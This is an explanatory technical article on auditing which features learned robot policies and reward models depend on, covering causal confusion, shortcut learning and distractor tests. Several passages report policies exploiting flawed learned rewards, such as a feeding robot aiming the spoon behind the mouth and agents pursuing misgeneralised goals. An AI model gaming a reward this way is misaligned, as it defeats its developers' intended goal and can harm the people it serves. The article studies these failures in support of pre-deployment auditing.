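# Diagnosing which features a learned policy or reward actually depends on

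## How policies and rewards are learned from human behaviour, and how they go wrong

A policy is a function that determines what a robot or program does in each situation. A reward function scores what happens, and developers train policies to achieve a high total score. For many tasks, such as clearing a table or driving through a town, nobody can write either function by hand, so developers train them on human behaviour, using recordings of people doing the task or people's judgements of which of two attempts went better. The trained function may then score well on every test drawn from the same recordings while depending on something that merely accompanied the goal, such as the colour of the wall behind the table. Researchers have developed several families of methods for finding such dependences before deployment.

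### States, actions and returns

Sutton and Barto (2018) set out the vocabulary in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* of the standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*. The agent is the learner and decision maker, and the environment is everything outside it. At time $t$ the environment is in a state $s_t$. For a car, the state includes its position and speed, the traffic lights and the pedestrians. The agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. This step is called a transition and written $(s, a, s')$. Often the agent receives only an observation $o_t$ of the state, such as a camera image. A policy $\pi$ maps what the agent observes to an action.

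A reward function $R(s, a, s')$ attaches a number to each transition. The return is the sum of these numbers over time, with later ones counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. A reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now adds about 0.35 to the return when $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.90 when $\gamma = 0.99$. Reinforcement learning is the search for a policy with a high expected return, largely by trial and error. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

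### Three ways of learning from people

Behavioural cloning is the most direct route, and by the account of de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, it goes back to 1964. A person performs the task while a machine records pairs of observation and action, $(o_i, a_i)$. A network then learns to predict the action from the observation, exactly as an image classifier learns to predict a label. Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025), in *GABRIL*, write the quantity to minimise as

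$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(o_i), a_i\big),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error on one pair: cross-entropy if the actions come from a short list, squared error if they are continuous, like a steering angle. No term in the formula depends on the person's reasons. Demonstrations give the robot the *what* and leave it to work out the *why*, as Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, put it.

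Inverse reinforcement learning tries to explain an expert's demonstrations by finding a reward function under which they would make sense. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) describes this as inverting a model of how the expert plans. Many reward functions fit the same demonstrations. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the degenerate case of a reward that is zero everywhere, under which every policy has a return of zero and the expert's policy is as optimal as any other. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because certain changes to a reward (potential shaping is the best known) leave its optimal policies unchanged. Algorithms resolve the remaining, harmful ambiguity by assumption, for instance by preferring the reward that separates the expert's behaviour most widely from the alternatives.

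The third route asks people to compare instead of demonstrate, which suits tasks that a person can recognise but not perform, such as a backflip by a one-legged robot. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and asked which was better. To turn the answers into a reward model $\hat r$, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for deriving scores from pairwise contests. Add up the predicted reward over each clip, and write the totals as $\hat R(A)$ and $\hat R(B)$. The predicted probability that a person prefers B is

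$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{\hat R(B)}}{e^{\hat R(A)} + e^{\hat R(B)}}.$$

Suppose clip A's predicted rewards total 2 and clip B's total 3. Then $P(B \succ A) = e^3/(e^2+e^3) \approx 0.73$. Only the difference matters, so totals of 102 and 103 would give the same probability, just as Elo predicts a chess result from the gap between the players' ratings. Training adjusts $\hat r$ to make the recorded answers more probable. If the person chose B, the loss on this pair is $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If they chose A, the loss is 1.31, and training on this pair would raise A's total relative to B's until A's was higher. Christiano and colleagues also allowed for careless answers by assuming that one in ten is random. This lowers 0.73 to about 0.71 and keeps the predicted probability from exceeding 95%, however large the difference in reward.

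A reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy against the reward model, and the policy reaches situations that were not among the human comparisons used to train that model.

### The brake light

De Haan and colleagues give an example in which two identical networks learn to drive by behavioural cloning. Model A receives images showing the windscreen and the dashboard, which has an indicator light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Model B receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both models reach a low training loss, but on the road model B drives well and model A does not, because model A brakes only when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

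A hypothetical example illustrates how strongly the data favour this mistake. An hour of driving, recorded at ten frames a second, contains 36,000 frames and twenty stops of five seconds each. If the light lags the pedal by one frame, the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong once at the start of each stop, when the driver is braking but the light is still off, and once at the end. That makes 40 errors, an accuracy of 99.9%, and the rule would be just as accurate on another hour with the same driver. A network that learned to recognise pedestrians and red traffic lights could improve on this by only a tenth of a percentage point. But if the rule controls the car, the car never brakes, because the light starts off and only braking would turn it on.

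The light is a spurious feature, meaning that it is correlated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Causal confusion is reliance on such features instead of the ones that do determine the answer. De Haan and colleagues produced it in simulated control tasks and Atari games. They also point out that switching the light on or off by hand would expose the confusion, because this would change the braking of a policy that follows the light but not that of the human driver.

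Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, cite earlier work that denied causal confusion altogether and attributed the failures to covariate shift, a change in the inputs the policy meets, caused by feedback from its own actions. The disagreement matters a good deal for choosing a remedy but less for detection, since on either account model A's braking responds to the light and a test can show it. Guo and colleagues take a similar view, calling this family of failures, whatever its name, "a standing hazard of imitation learning rather than a solved problem". They include the inertia problem, in which a driving policy that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped, and the copycat problem, in which a policy that receives past observations learns to repeat its last action.

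### What changes once the system acts

Ordinary tests miss the brake-light rule because they draw on the same distribution as the training data, where the light is still an excellent predictor. Distribution shift is a difference between the situations in training and those in use. A cloned policy causes such a shift simply by acting, because what the camera sees then depends on the policy's choices instead of the driver's.

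Optimising a policy for a learned reward shifts its behaviour towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including behaviour it scores too highly by mistake. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe an example with a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth. In the training data, the spoon nearly always approached from in front of the face, where the distance equals the *signed* difference in position, and the reward model learned to use the signed difference. When the spoon is ten centimetres behind the mouth, the distance is ten but the signed difference is minus ten, which gets a higher learned reward than feeding the person. The reward model predicted 97.6% of held-out preferences correctly, but a policy optimised for it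 earned a true return of −27, against 129 for a policy trained on the true reward. Under the learned reward, the first policy scored 277 and the second 124, so the low true return was not due to a failure of the optimiser. Tien and colleagues use the term reward misidentification for this pattern, in which a reward model has low test error but a policy optimised for it does poorly under the true reward.

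Christiano and colleagues saw a similar failure in the video game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons at the start and none during training, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys. Their solution was to keep asking people about the policy's current behaviour, so that the labels covered what the policy was doing at the time, but this helps only as long as people keep providing labels.

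The large visual reward models now used in robotics carry the same risk. *CriticHack* (2026) optimises robot policies against frozen reward models that receive only video frames, then checks the outcome using simulator state that those models never receive. In one task, the robot must open the middle drawer of a cabinet, and when it fails, it typically pulls the upper drawer, already partly open, further out. Discussing this work in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that optimising against a frozen reward can increase both task success and wrong-object failures. They conclude that the accuracy a reward model needs depends on the strength of the optimisation against it. Ranking finished attempts requires only the right order, but training a policy step by step is far more demanding because optimisation will push the policy towards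 cases where motion or appearance does not reflect success at the task.

### Why recordings of people are full of correlates

Recordings of human behaviour contain regularities in how people act, how they arrange their surroundings and where the cameras are placed. A learned policy or reward can depend on any of these regularities instead of the goal.

Layout is the simplest case. In an example from Dai and colleagues, a person teaches a robot to fetch a coffee cup that always stands next to a bowl. The demonstrations fit "reach for the cup" and "go to the place beside the bowl" equally well. When Dai and colleagues trained existing methods on their coffee task, the robot could learn to focus on the bowl and then fail to make coffee once the bowl was gone.

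A policy can also come to depend on camera framing, and pooling data from many laboratories makes this worse. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, fine-tuned a large pretrained policy, $\pi_0$, on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. It succeeded in only 20% of trials that paired an instruction with the other viewpoint. Success rose to 75% after they added demonstrations with a third object filmed from both viewpoints.

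They also worked out how strong the association must be. Take two datasets that share no viewpoints and no tasks, and let viewpoint and task be independent *within* each. In the pooled data the two are nevertheless correlated, with a normalised mutual information (0 for independence, 1 for a perfect match) of

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C + 4},$$

where $C$ adds up the entropies, in bits, of the viewpoints and the tasks inside each dataset. With a single viewpoint and a single task per dataset $C$ is 0 and the match is perfect. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each, $C$ is 8 and the value falls to one third. So careful collection at every site still leaves a shortcut in the whole.

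Elapsed time also correlates with progress, because people usually do the steps of a task in the same order. In a successful recording of someone cooking, the meal is further along each minute, so a clock predicts progress about as well as the food does. In *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?*, de Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) tested networks that estimate how complete an activity is. They used three video collections, the first of sport and other everyday activities, the second of cooking and the third of gallbladder surgery. No network beat a baseline that ignored the picture and counted frames on the first two collections. Two beat it slightly on surgery, where the visible instruments reveal the phase of the operation. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (2024) reports that large vision-language models shown frames in chronological order also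 tend to output steadily rising values, whatever the task or the quality of the attempt, and proposes shuffling the frames to prevent this. Shuffling does not seem to have solved the problem. Liang and colleagues compared 27 current evaluators on real robot executions. When executions suffered setbacks or ended unfinished, the outputs of nearly two thirds of the evaluators mostly tracked elapsed time more closely than the state of the task.

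The volume of such recordings is growing fast. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) draws on a collection of one million hours of human activity. Its results suggest that scale helps, since first-person human video was far more varied than robot data in its scenes, objects and movements, and policies pretrained on it coped better with unfamiliar tasks. Variety breaks up accidental pairings like the cup and the bowl, but only if the features vary independently of each other. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoints, success on new combinations dropped to zero. More video also won't separate progress from elapsed time if every recording shows a task going well.

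### The question, and what an auditor has to work with

Anyone who checks a policy or reward model before deployment therefore needs to know which features its output depends on, and what happens when those features diverge from the intended goal. Test accuracy does not show this. Missing a spurious feature can cause harm, and so can wrongly blaming another feature. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that pulls books from a shelf, horizontally or vertically depending on whether another book lies on top. In its training, each motion mostly went with one background colour. One diagnostic method, which trains classifiers to tell failed attempts from successful ones, appeared to identify the stacked book as the cause of failure, but the actual cause was the white background.

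What an auditor can learn about a policy or reward model depends on their access to it. With access only to outputs, as with a commercial model behind an interface, the auditor can submit inputs and read the resulting actions or scores. This is enough to test edits to the input, such as masking the dashboard. With a simulator, the auditor can also observe consequences by running the policy, or by training a new policy against the reward model and seeing what behaviour it learns. The training data show which features accompanied the goal, and therefore which are worth testing, but not which ones the network uses. Xing and colleagues measured how fragmented a collection of over a million robot episodes was, but could not pinpoint the correlations that policies trained on it exploit. With the weights, an auditor can compute how sensitive an output is to each part of the input, and can read or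 replace the network's internal activations.

A trusted reference reward would be more useful than any of these, because the auditor could compare the learned reward with it directly. Tien and colleagues had one, and *CriticHack* has one in the simulator's record of whether the task was complete. Outside research, a reference reward is usually unavailable, because people learn rewards from preferences mainly for tasks where no one has a reward function.

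## What it means for a learned function to depend on a feature

An auditor who reports that a policy "depends on the brake light" could mean any of five things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. Here $f$ is the learned function, either a policy or a reward model, and $z$ is the feature.

1. Correlation: across some set of inputs, the output of $f$ varies with $z$.
2. Decodability: a probe, which is a small model trained on the internal activations of $f$, can predict $z$.
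3. Local sensitivity: a tiny change in the part of the input that encodes $z$ changes the output. The gradient $\partial f/\partial z$ measures this.
4. Response to intervention: setting $z$ to another value, with everything else held fixed, changes the output.
5. Effect on behaviour: over a whole episode, the policy (or a policy trained on the reward) would act differently without $z$.

The output of a policy that brakes only for obstacles still correlates almost perfectly with the light, and the policy's network may well represent the light without using it. So neither correlation nor decodability shows that switching the light would change the policy's output.

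Gradients are limited in a different way, because they cover only small changes. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) point this out in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, where they compute gradients for reward models. Suppose a policy brakes when the light's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, exceeds 0.5. The gradient is zero when the light is fully off or fully on, yet switching the light changes the action.

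Intervention is closer to what most people mean by dependence, but it is hard to hold everything else fixed. For example, masking the dashboard to hide one feature also hides the speedometer. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, call an intervention "fat-hand" if it unintentionally alters other relevant things. They also distinguish editing a video game's pixels from editing the game state that the pixels depict. Blurring a patch of the screen can produce an image that the game could never generate, and the network's response to that image may be weak evidence of how it responds to real changes.

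A change in one action need not change the outcome of the episode. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, retells an example from the philosopher Ned Hall in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and lives. Ducking depended on the boulder and survival depended on ducking, but survival did not depend on the boulder. Conversely, ice on the road changes how a drive goes even if the policy receives no information about ice.

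### Four braking policies

Let $x=1$ if there is an obstacle ahead and $z=1$ if the brake light is on. In the training data, both are 1 in 49% of frames and both are 0 in another 49%. The two mismatches, $(x,z)=(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, make up 1% each. The driver brakes exactly when there is an obstacle. Four simple policies fit these data well. For the last column of the table, we assume that the light is initially off and follows the pedal by one frame.

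| Policy | Training error | Flips that change the output at (1,1) | Flips that change the output at (0,0) | On the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| brake if $x$ | 0% | $x$ alone; both | $x$ alone; both | brakes for obstacles |
| brake if $z$ | 2% | $z$ alone; both | $z$ alone; both | never brakes |
| brake if $x$ or $z$ | 1% | only both together | $x$ alone; $z$ alone; both | brakes at the first obstacle and never lets go |
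| brake if $x$ and $z$ | 1% | $x$ alone; $z$ alone; both | only both together | never brakes |

The "or" policy errs at $(0,1)$, where it brakes unnecessarily, and the "and" policy errs at $(1,0)$, where it fails to brake. We cannot tell from correlation which feature either policy uses, because each policy's output agrees with $x$ in 99% of frames and with $z$ in 99%.

At $(1,1)$, the "or" policy still brakes if we switch off only the light, because of the obstacle, or remove only the obstacle, because of the light. An auditor who tried one edit at a time from this input would conclude that the policy used neither feature, when it uses both. From $(0,0)$, switching on the light or adding the obstacle is enough to make it brake. The "and" policy stops braking after either edit alone at $(1,1)$, but neither edit alone has any effect at $(0,0)$.

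Lawyers call the single edit the but-for test: would the car have braked but for the light? Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, goes through the same two cases with a forest fire, a lightning strike and a dropped match. Each event is a cause if the fire needs both, but neither passes the but-for test if either is enough to start it. Earlier versions of the definition let one suppose that nobody dropped the match, and so counted the lightning as a cause in the second case too. Halpern's modified version forbids changing the match when testing the lightning, and so counts the pair as the cause and each event as only part of it. *Tracing Actual Causes with Counterfactual Witness Maps* (2026) gets the same result by a different calculation. An auditor doesn't need to settle what to call the lightning. It is more useful to know that all these definitions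 define a cause relative to a model and to the situation that actually occurred.

The same asymmetry affects experiments inside networks. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider a component C that combines inputs from components A and B. Corrupting one component at a time in a normal run reveals A and B if C needs both, but not if either is enough. Restoring one at a time in a corrupted run reveals them if either is enough, but not if C needs both. They stress that the two methods are not symmetric, because corrupting tests whether a component is necessary and restoring tests whether it is sufficient.

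### Starting point, contrast and distribution

A claim of dependence is therefore incomplete until it specifies where the edit starts, what the new value is and which inputs the auditor averages over. For the brake light, one summary is the share of frames in which flipping it changes the action:

$$E_D(z) = P_{(x,z)\sim D}\big[f(x,z) \neq f(x,1-z)\big].$$

Over the training distribution, this score is 0 for the $x$ policy, 1 for the $z$ policy and 0.5 for the other two. An auditor might test only frames with an obstacle, which seems sensible for a safety check on braking. The "or" policy would then score 0, the same as the $x$ policy, which ignores the light, and the "and" policy would score 1. On frames without an obstacle, the "or" and "and" scores swap.

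When a feature can take more than two values, a test of whether a function depends on it can give different results depending on which value replaces the original. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a yellow line in a small maze, then gave them a choice between a yellow gem and a line in another colour. When the line was red, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as if they had learned the colour. When it was green, many went for the line, as if they had learned the shape. The likely explanation is that the network receives the image as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is red plus green. An agent that finds its goal through the green channel therefore gets much the same signal from a green line as from a yellow one.

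As for the distribution, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, trained classifiers on two correlated features, then tested them on an even grid of 900 combinations, most of them rare in training. Their reliance score is

$$\frac{2}{n}\left(\Big|\sum_i \hat y_i s_i\Big| - \Big|\sum_i \hat y_i c_i\Big|\right),$$

where $\hat y_i$ is the decision (1 or 0), and $s_i$ and $c_i$ are $+1$ or $-1$ according to the shortcut and the core feature. Take the light as the shortcut and the obstacle as the core feature. On an even grid of the four combinations, the $x$ policy scores −1 and the $z$ policy +1. Computed over the training distribution instead, the scores are −0.04 and +0.04, a gap that is easy to miss. The "or" and "and" policies score 0 either way, and so does a policy that never brakes, so a zero does not mean that the shortcut is unused.

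Hermann and colleagues subtract the statistically best classifier's score from the trained classifier's score. If the core feature predicts the answer imperfectly, a correlated second feature adds information, so some reliance on it is correct for the training distribution. Whether that reliance is safe depends on whether the correlation will hold when the classifier is used.

### Redundancy and masking

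The "or" policy is a case of overdetermination, in which several causes are each sufficient. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls redundancy "a ubiquitous feature of neural networks". Mueller makes the same point, citing as indirect evidence that engineers can remove many of a network's weights without much loss of performance. One feature can also mask another. Philosophers call this preemption, where one cause produces the effect and a backup takes over only if the first fails. Removing the backup alone changes nothing, so its role becomes visible only when the first cause is removed.

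The remedy is to edit features jointly, and to add them where absent as well as remove them where present. The number of combinations grows quickly. Twenty candidate features give 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and about a million subsets in all. Mueller suggests searching greedily, keeping the edits already found and looking for other features that matter once those edits are in place.

It is less clear how much single edits miss in practice. Mueller concedes that nobody had shown strict overdetermination in a large language model. Components that do the same job usually add to each other's effect, so removing one causes a visible reduction. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which backups restored about 70% of a lost effect, leaving 30% to detect. A continuous score can reveal that remaining loss, but a binary output, such as whether a robot brakes, may not change at all.

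Exact duplicates are worse because the data don't determine their individual weights. Suppose a reward model computes $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$, where $z_1$ is the dashboard light and $z_2$ is its reflection in the windscreen, and the two always match. The data fix only the sum $w_1 + w_2$, so weights of $(1, 0)$, $(0.5, 0.5)$ and $(3, -2)$ fit equally well. But changing $z_1$ from 1 to 0 while leaving $z_2$ unchanged lowers the score by 1, 0.5 or 3, respectively.

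### Other hard cases

Sometimes the function uses the right feature in the wrong way. The feeding robot's reward model responded to the spoon's position, but it used a signed difference instead of a distance. Moving the spoon changes the score under either rule, so a test that only checks whether the score changes would pass this model. The auditor has to decide beforehand which way the output should move and by how much.

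Other features matter only in some contexts. If a policy uses the light only at night, and 2% of the frames are night frames, switching the light changes at most 2% of all actions, though it may change every action at night. This dependence is easy to miss unless day and night frames are averaged separately.

A reward function's output can depend on a feature even when the optimal policy does not. Potential shaping has this effect by construction, and Michaud and colleagues found it in a learned reward model. They trained the model in a grid world with one goal square, where the true reward was 1 for covering the goal and 0 otherwise. It learned to output 0 if a goal square was visible in the next frame and 1 if none was, which is equivalent when there is only one goal. In a world with two goals, one always remained visible, so the output on reaching a goal dropped to about 0. Elsewhere it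 was slightly negative. Judged by this intervention, the reward model had failed. Yet policies trained on it earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues describe this as luck. If the world contained an object that removed all the goals, a policy optimizing the learned reward would go to that object and earn a true return of zero.

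### When the data cannot settle it

In the braking example the features part in 2% of frames, and those frames are informative. Among them the $x$ policy is always right, the $z$ policy never, and the other two half the time. A thousand frames would contain about twenty. A hundred frames would contain none at all with a probability of 13%. If the features never part, a simple argument shows that more data will not help:

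1. In every available input, $x$ and $z$ have the same value.
2. "Brake if $x$" and "brake if $z$" give the same output whenever $x = z$.
3. Two functions with the same output on every available input get the same result on any test that uses only those inputs and outputs.
4. Further data from the same source will also have $x = z$.

So an auditor cannot determine from any amount of such data which of the two rules the network has learned. To find out, the auditor must obtain an input that separates the features, inspect the network's internals, or rely on an assumption from outside the data.

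Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, built training sets in which colour, shape and size always change together, so any one of them predicts the label perfectly. Only test images that mix the cues, such as one with the colour of class 3 and the shape of class 2, show which cue the network uses. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove that a similar problem arises for goals. If two objectives make the same policies optimal throughout training, and the training procedure doesn't favour one agent over another when both do equally well in training, it may produce an agent that pursues the wrong objective outside training.

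The problem remains even when an agent knows the effects of every action in training. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, describe a medical AI that knows one treatment works 40% of the time in ordinary patients and a second works 60% of the time. It is then used on patients taking another drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed value. Two internal models of the disease fit everything observed so far. Under one, the first treatment would now work 20% of the time and the second 80%. Under the other, the figures would be 80% and 40%, so the system would choose the first treatment instead of the second. Bellot and colleagues also show that a competent agent's past behaviour sometimes rules out particular choices in the new setting, more readily if the fixed value was already common in training.

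The fourth premise is empirical, and a robotics experiment tests it. In *PerturBot*, Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a robot policy on between 125 and 1,000 demonstrations of the same kind. Success rose from 30% to 48%, but a score from 0 to 1 for whether the actions followed the task evidence instead of a shortcut rose only from 0.21 to 0.25. In their terms, the evidence $e$ adds almost no information about the decision $d$ once the shortcut $s$ is known, or $I(d; e \mid s) \approx 0$. One reason is that $s$ and $e$ always coincide. Another is that the decision never varies. If every recorded grasp succeeds, the robot always lifts after closing the gripper, so the recordings cannot teach it to check whether it is holding anything.

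For rewards inferred from demonstrations, the separating input can be a new environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that observing the demonstrator in several well-chosen environments can remove the harmful part of the ambiguity between rewards.

### Objections to the argument

The most serious objection is that the rule a network learns is not a random pick from those that fit the data. Scimeca and colleagues found that three quite different architectures trained on simple images nearly always came to rely on colour, with little variation across ten random initialisations, and they attribute this to a bias towards simple functions. Hermann and colleagues found that networks can rely more on a less predictive feature than on a more predictive one if the less predictive feature is easier to extract, for instance because it covers more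 pixels. An auditor who knows these tendencies can make a good guess about which feature a network depends on before running any test.

This is right, but it supplies the missing assumption rather than refuting the argument. Both rules assign the same probability to data in which the features always occur together, so by Bayes' theorem such data doesn't change the odds between them. An auditor who begins 90% confident that the network uses colour will still be 90% confident after a million more such images.

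A guess from prior knowledge is also about a training procedure, while the audit concerns one trained network. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) describes procedures that choose arbitrarily among predictors with equally good test scores. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained over a thousand maze agents and found that changing only the random seed was enough to switch some from one goal object to the other. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was both highly capable and strongly inclined to take a white gem over a yellow line. Training history matters too. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) reports that image classifiers relied less on a cue if it had predicted the label poorly early in training, but that later fine-tuning on shortcut-rich data could quickly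 undo this. Prior knowledge is therefore a good guide to which features to test first, but it doesn't replace testing them. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) similarly concludes that, without additional assumptions, performance on familiar data cannot identify which model will generalise.

Even if two features always vary together in training, it can matter which one the policy uses, because they may not vary together in deployment. The policy's own actions can separate them, as with the brake light.

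Inspecting the function's internals only partly avoids the argument. An auditor who has the weights can trace whether an output is connected to the pixels of the light or to those of the road, which amounts to working out what the function would do on inputs outside the data. But if the auditor has only recordings in which the light and the road always appear together, an internal unit that is active whenever both are present could represent either one.

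## Distractor tests: adding and removing irrelevant inputs

If two features always occur together in the data, an auditor can still separate them by withholding one from the network and training again. A distractor is an input that has no bearing on the right answer, whether or not it correlates with it. In a distractor test, the auditor trains two networks with the same architecture on the same data. Only one of them receives the suspected distractor. The auditor then compares their error $L$ on held-out data and their performance $J$ once they act. For reward models, $J$ is the performance of a policy optimised for the model. The symptom of causal confusion is

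$$L_{\text{with}} \le L_{\text{without}} \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{with}} < J_{\text{without}}.$$

In words, the extra input improves prediction of the recorded behaviour, or at least doesn't harm it, but makes the resulting behaviour worse. Masking the dashboard in the brake-light example is a test of this kind. If the input improves both the prediction and the resulting behaviour, it is probably useful and not a distractor.

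### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested this idea in a controlled experiment in 2019, using the expert's previous action as the distractor. Experts usually repeat their previous action, so it predicts the current one well without causing it. The demonstrations came from policies trained by reinforcement learning on five tasks: MountainCar (getting a weak car out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For MountainCar and Hopper, they added the previous action to the network's inputs. The comparison network received random noise instead, so both networks had the same number of inputs. For the games, they showed the previous action as a small number in the corner of the screen, and the comparison network received the ordinary screen.

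Held-out error was low in both conditions, but the networks that received the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match the others' play, or never matched it. In Pong, the network that received the previous action had the lower held-out error but lost its games.

De Haan and colleagues also cite a driving study by Wang and colleagues in the video game GTA V, where the extra input was the car's recent path. Policies with this history predicted held-out actions better than those without it (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better), but they covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. The collision counts varied widely, and a car's recent path isn't a pure distractor, since it contains useful information such as speed. The result is still useful evidence because nobody had added the input to mislead the policy.

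### Searching for the right inputs

With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets that the expert might be using, and nobody can train a network for each. De Haan and colleagues train one network to stand in for all of them. They write a subset as a mask $G$, a list of $n$ zeros and ones, and draw a new random mask for every training example. The network receives the inputs multiplied by the mask, so that the excluded ones become zero, together with the mask itself:

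$$\pi_G(X) = f([X \odot G,\; G]).$$

After training, setting $G$ gives the policy that uses only those inputs. There are two ways to find the best mask.

One way to choose which inputs a policy should use is to run it in the environment with different inputs masked, record the total reward of each episode, and fit a linear model that gives each input a weight. Suppose a braking policy has two inputs, obstacle and light, and earns 100 with the obstacle alone, 20 with both, and 0 with the light alone or with neither. Episodes with the obstacle average 60 and those without it average 0, so the obstacle's weight is +60. Episodes with the light average 10 and those without it average 50, so the light's weight is −40. The search therefore keeps the obstacle and drops the light.

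The other way is to collect situations in which the masks lead to the most different actions, ask the expert what they would do in each, and keep the mask whose actions best match the expert's answers.

On MountainCar and Hopper, both versions found the correct inputs. The version that runs the policy needed tens of episodes. The version that asks the expert needed far fewer answers than DAgger, a standard method that keeps asking the expert about situations the policy gets itself into. DAgger needed tens of thousands of answers on Hopper. Images are harder because a mask over single pixels is useless. For the games, de Haan and colleagues first trained an encoder to compress each screen into 30 numbers, hoping each number would describe one thing, and applied the masks to those numbers. The table gives the scores, with the search limited to 1,000 episodes.

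| Game | Ordinary screen | Previous action shown | Encoded, ordinary | Encoded, previous action shown | Encoded, shown, after mask search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 15.0 | −4.0 | 12.3 | −4.0 | 11.6 |
| Enduro | 39.5 | 30.5 | 36.7 | 28.2 | 32.4 |
| UpNDown | 80.9 | 24.8 | 54.5 | 24.0 | 66.3 |

The search recovered nearly all of the lost performance in Pong and about half in Enduro. To see what it had excluded in Pong, de Haan and colleagues replaced the excluded numbers with random values and decoded the result back into a picture. Only the digit changed, while the ball and paddles stayed where they were. Asking the expert did not work on the games, which they attribute to expert agreement being an imperfect proxy for reward. The version that worked on images therefore needs a reliable score for each episode, so people who learn a policy from demonstrations because they have no such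 score cannot use it.

### Recent robot policies

The previous action in the corner of an Atari screen is an artificial distractor, but current robots have a similar problem. Most robot policies receive camera images together with the proprioceptive state, which is the robot's own measurements of its joint angles and hand position. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*, fine-tuned the policy $\pi_0$ with and without this state to put a pen into a holder on a table 80 cm high. At that height, both versions succeeded in all 30 trials. At 72 cm, the version with the state failed every time and the version without it succeeded every time. At 90 cm, the version with the state failed all 30 trials, while the version without it succeeded in 17, or 29 with wider-angle cameras. On a table of fixed height, the height of the hand predicts when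 to close the gripper about as well as the sight of the pen does.

The effect also persisted with a large dataset. Zhao and colleagues collected 10,000 demonstrations of folding a shirt, about 80 hours, and tested the policies with the robot's arms moved sideways by 15 cm. The policies succeeded 18% of the time with the state as an input and 83% without it. The demonstrations deliberately covered a narrow range of positions, so the result applies to more data of the same kind and is weak evidence about more varied data.

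The evidence in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is weaker than it looks. They added the mask search to ACT, a policy that predicts a short sequence of actions at a time, and had two simulated arms hand over a cube while six other cubes lay on the table. Removing the six cubes cut success from 89% to 23% for ordinary ACT, but only from 96% to 82% with the mask search. They attribute the fall to causal confusion, but the six cubes had the same colours and positions in every demonstration, and something that never varies cannot correlate with the expert's actions. The empty table may instead have looked unfamiliar to the network. One of their controls supports this explanation. When the six cubes were present in every demonstration but varied in colour and position, ACT still managed only 34% on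 the empty table. A randomly chosen mask reached 48%, so a good part of the improvement came from training with masks at all rather than from finding the right one.

Recent work also suggests that comparing held-out errors can mislead. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, built simulated tasks with scripted demonstrations that imitate the structure of human ones. Held-out loss kept rising during training while success held steady or improved, and the network with the lowest held-out loss performed much worse than the final one. *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) compares held-out losses with the results of 930 trials on a real arm. For diffusion and flow-matching policies, which produce an action by gradually refining random noise, the loss and the error in the action moved in opposite directions during training. An auditor of such a policy should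 therefore compare action errors, although Park and Levine found that even these track success imperfectly.

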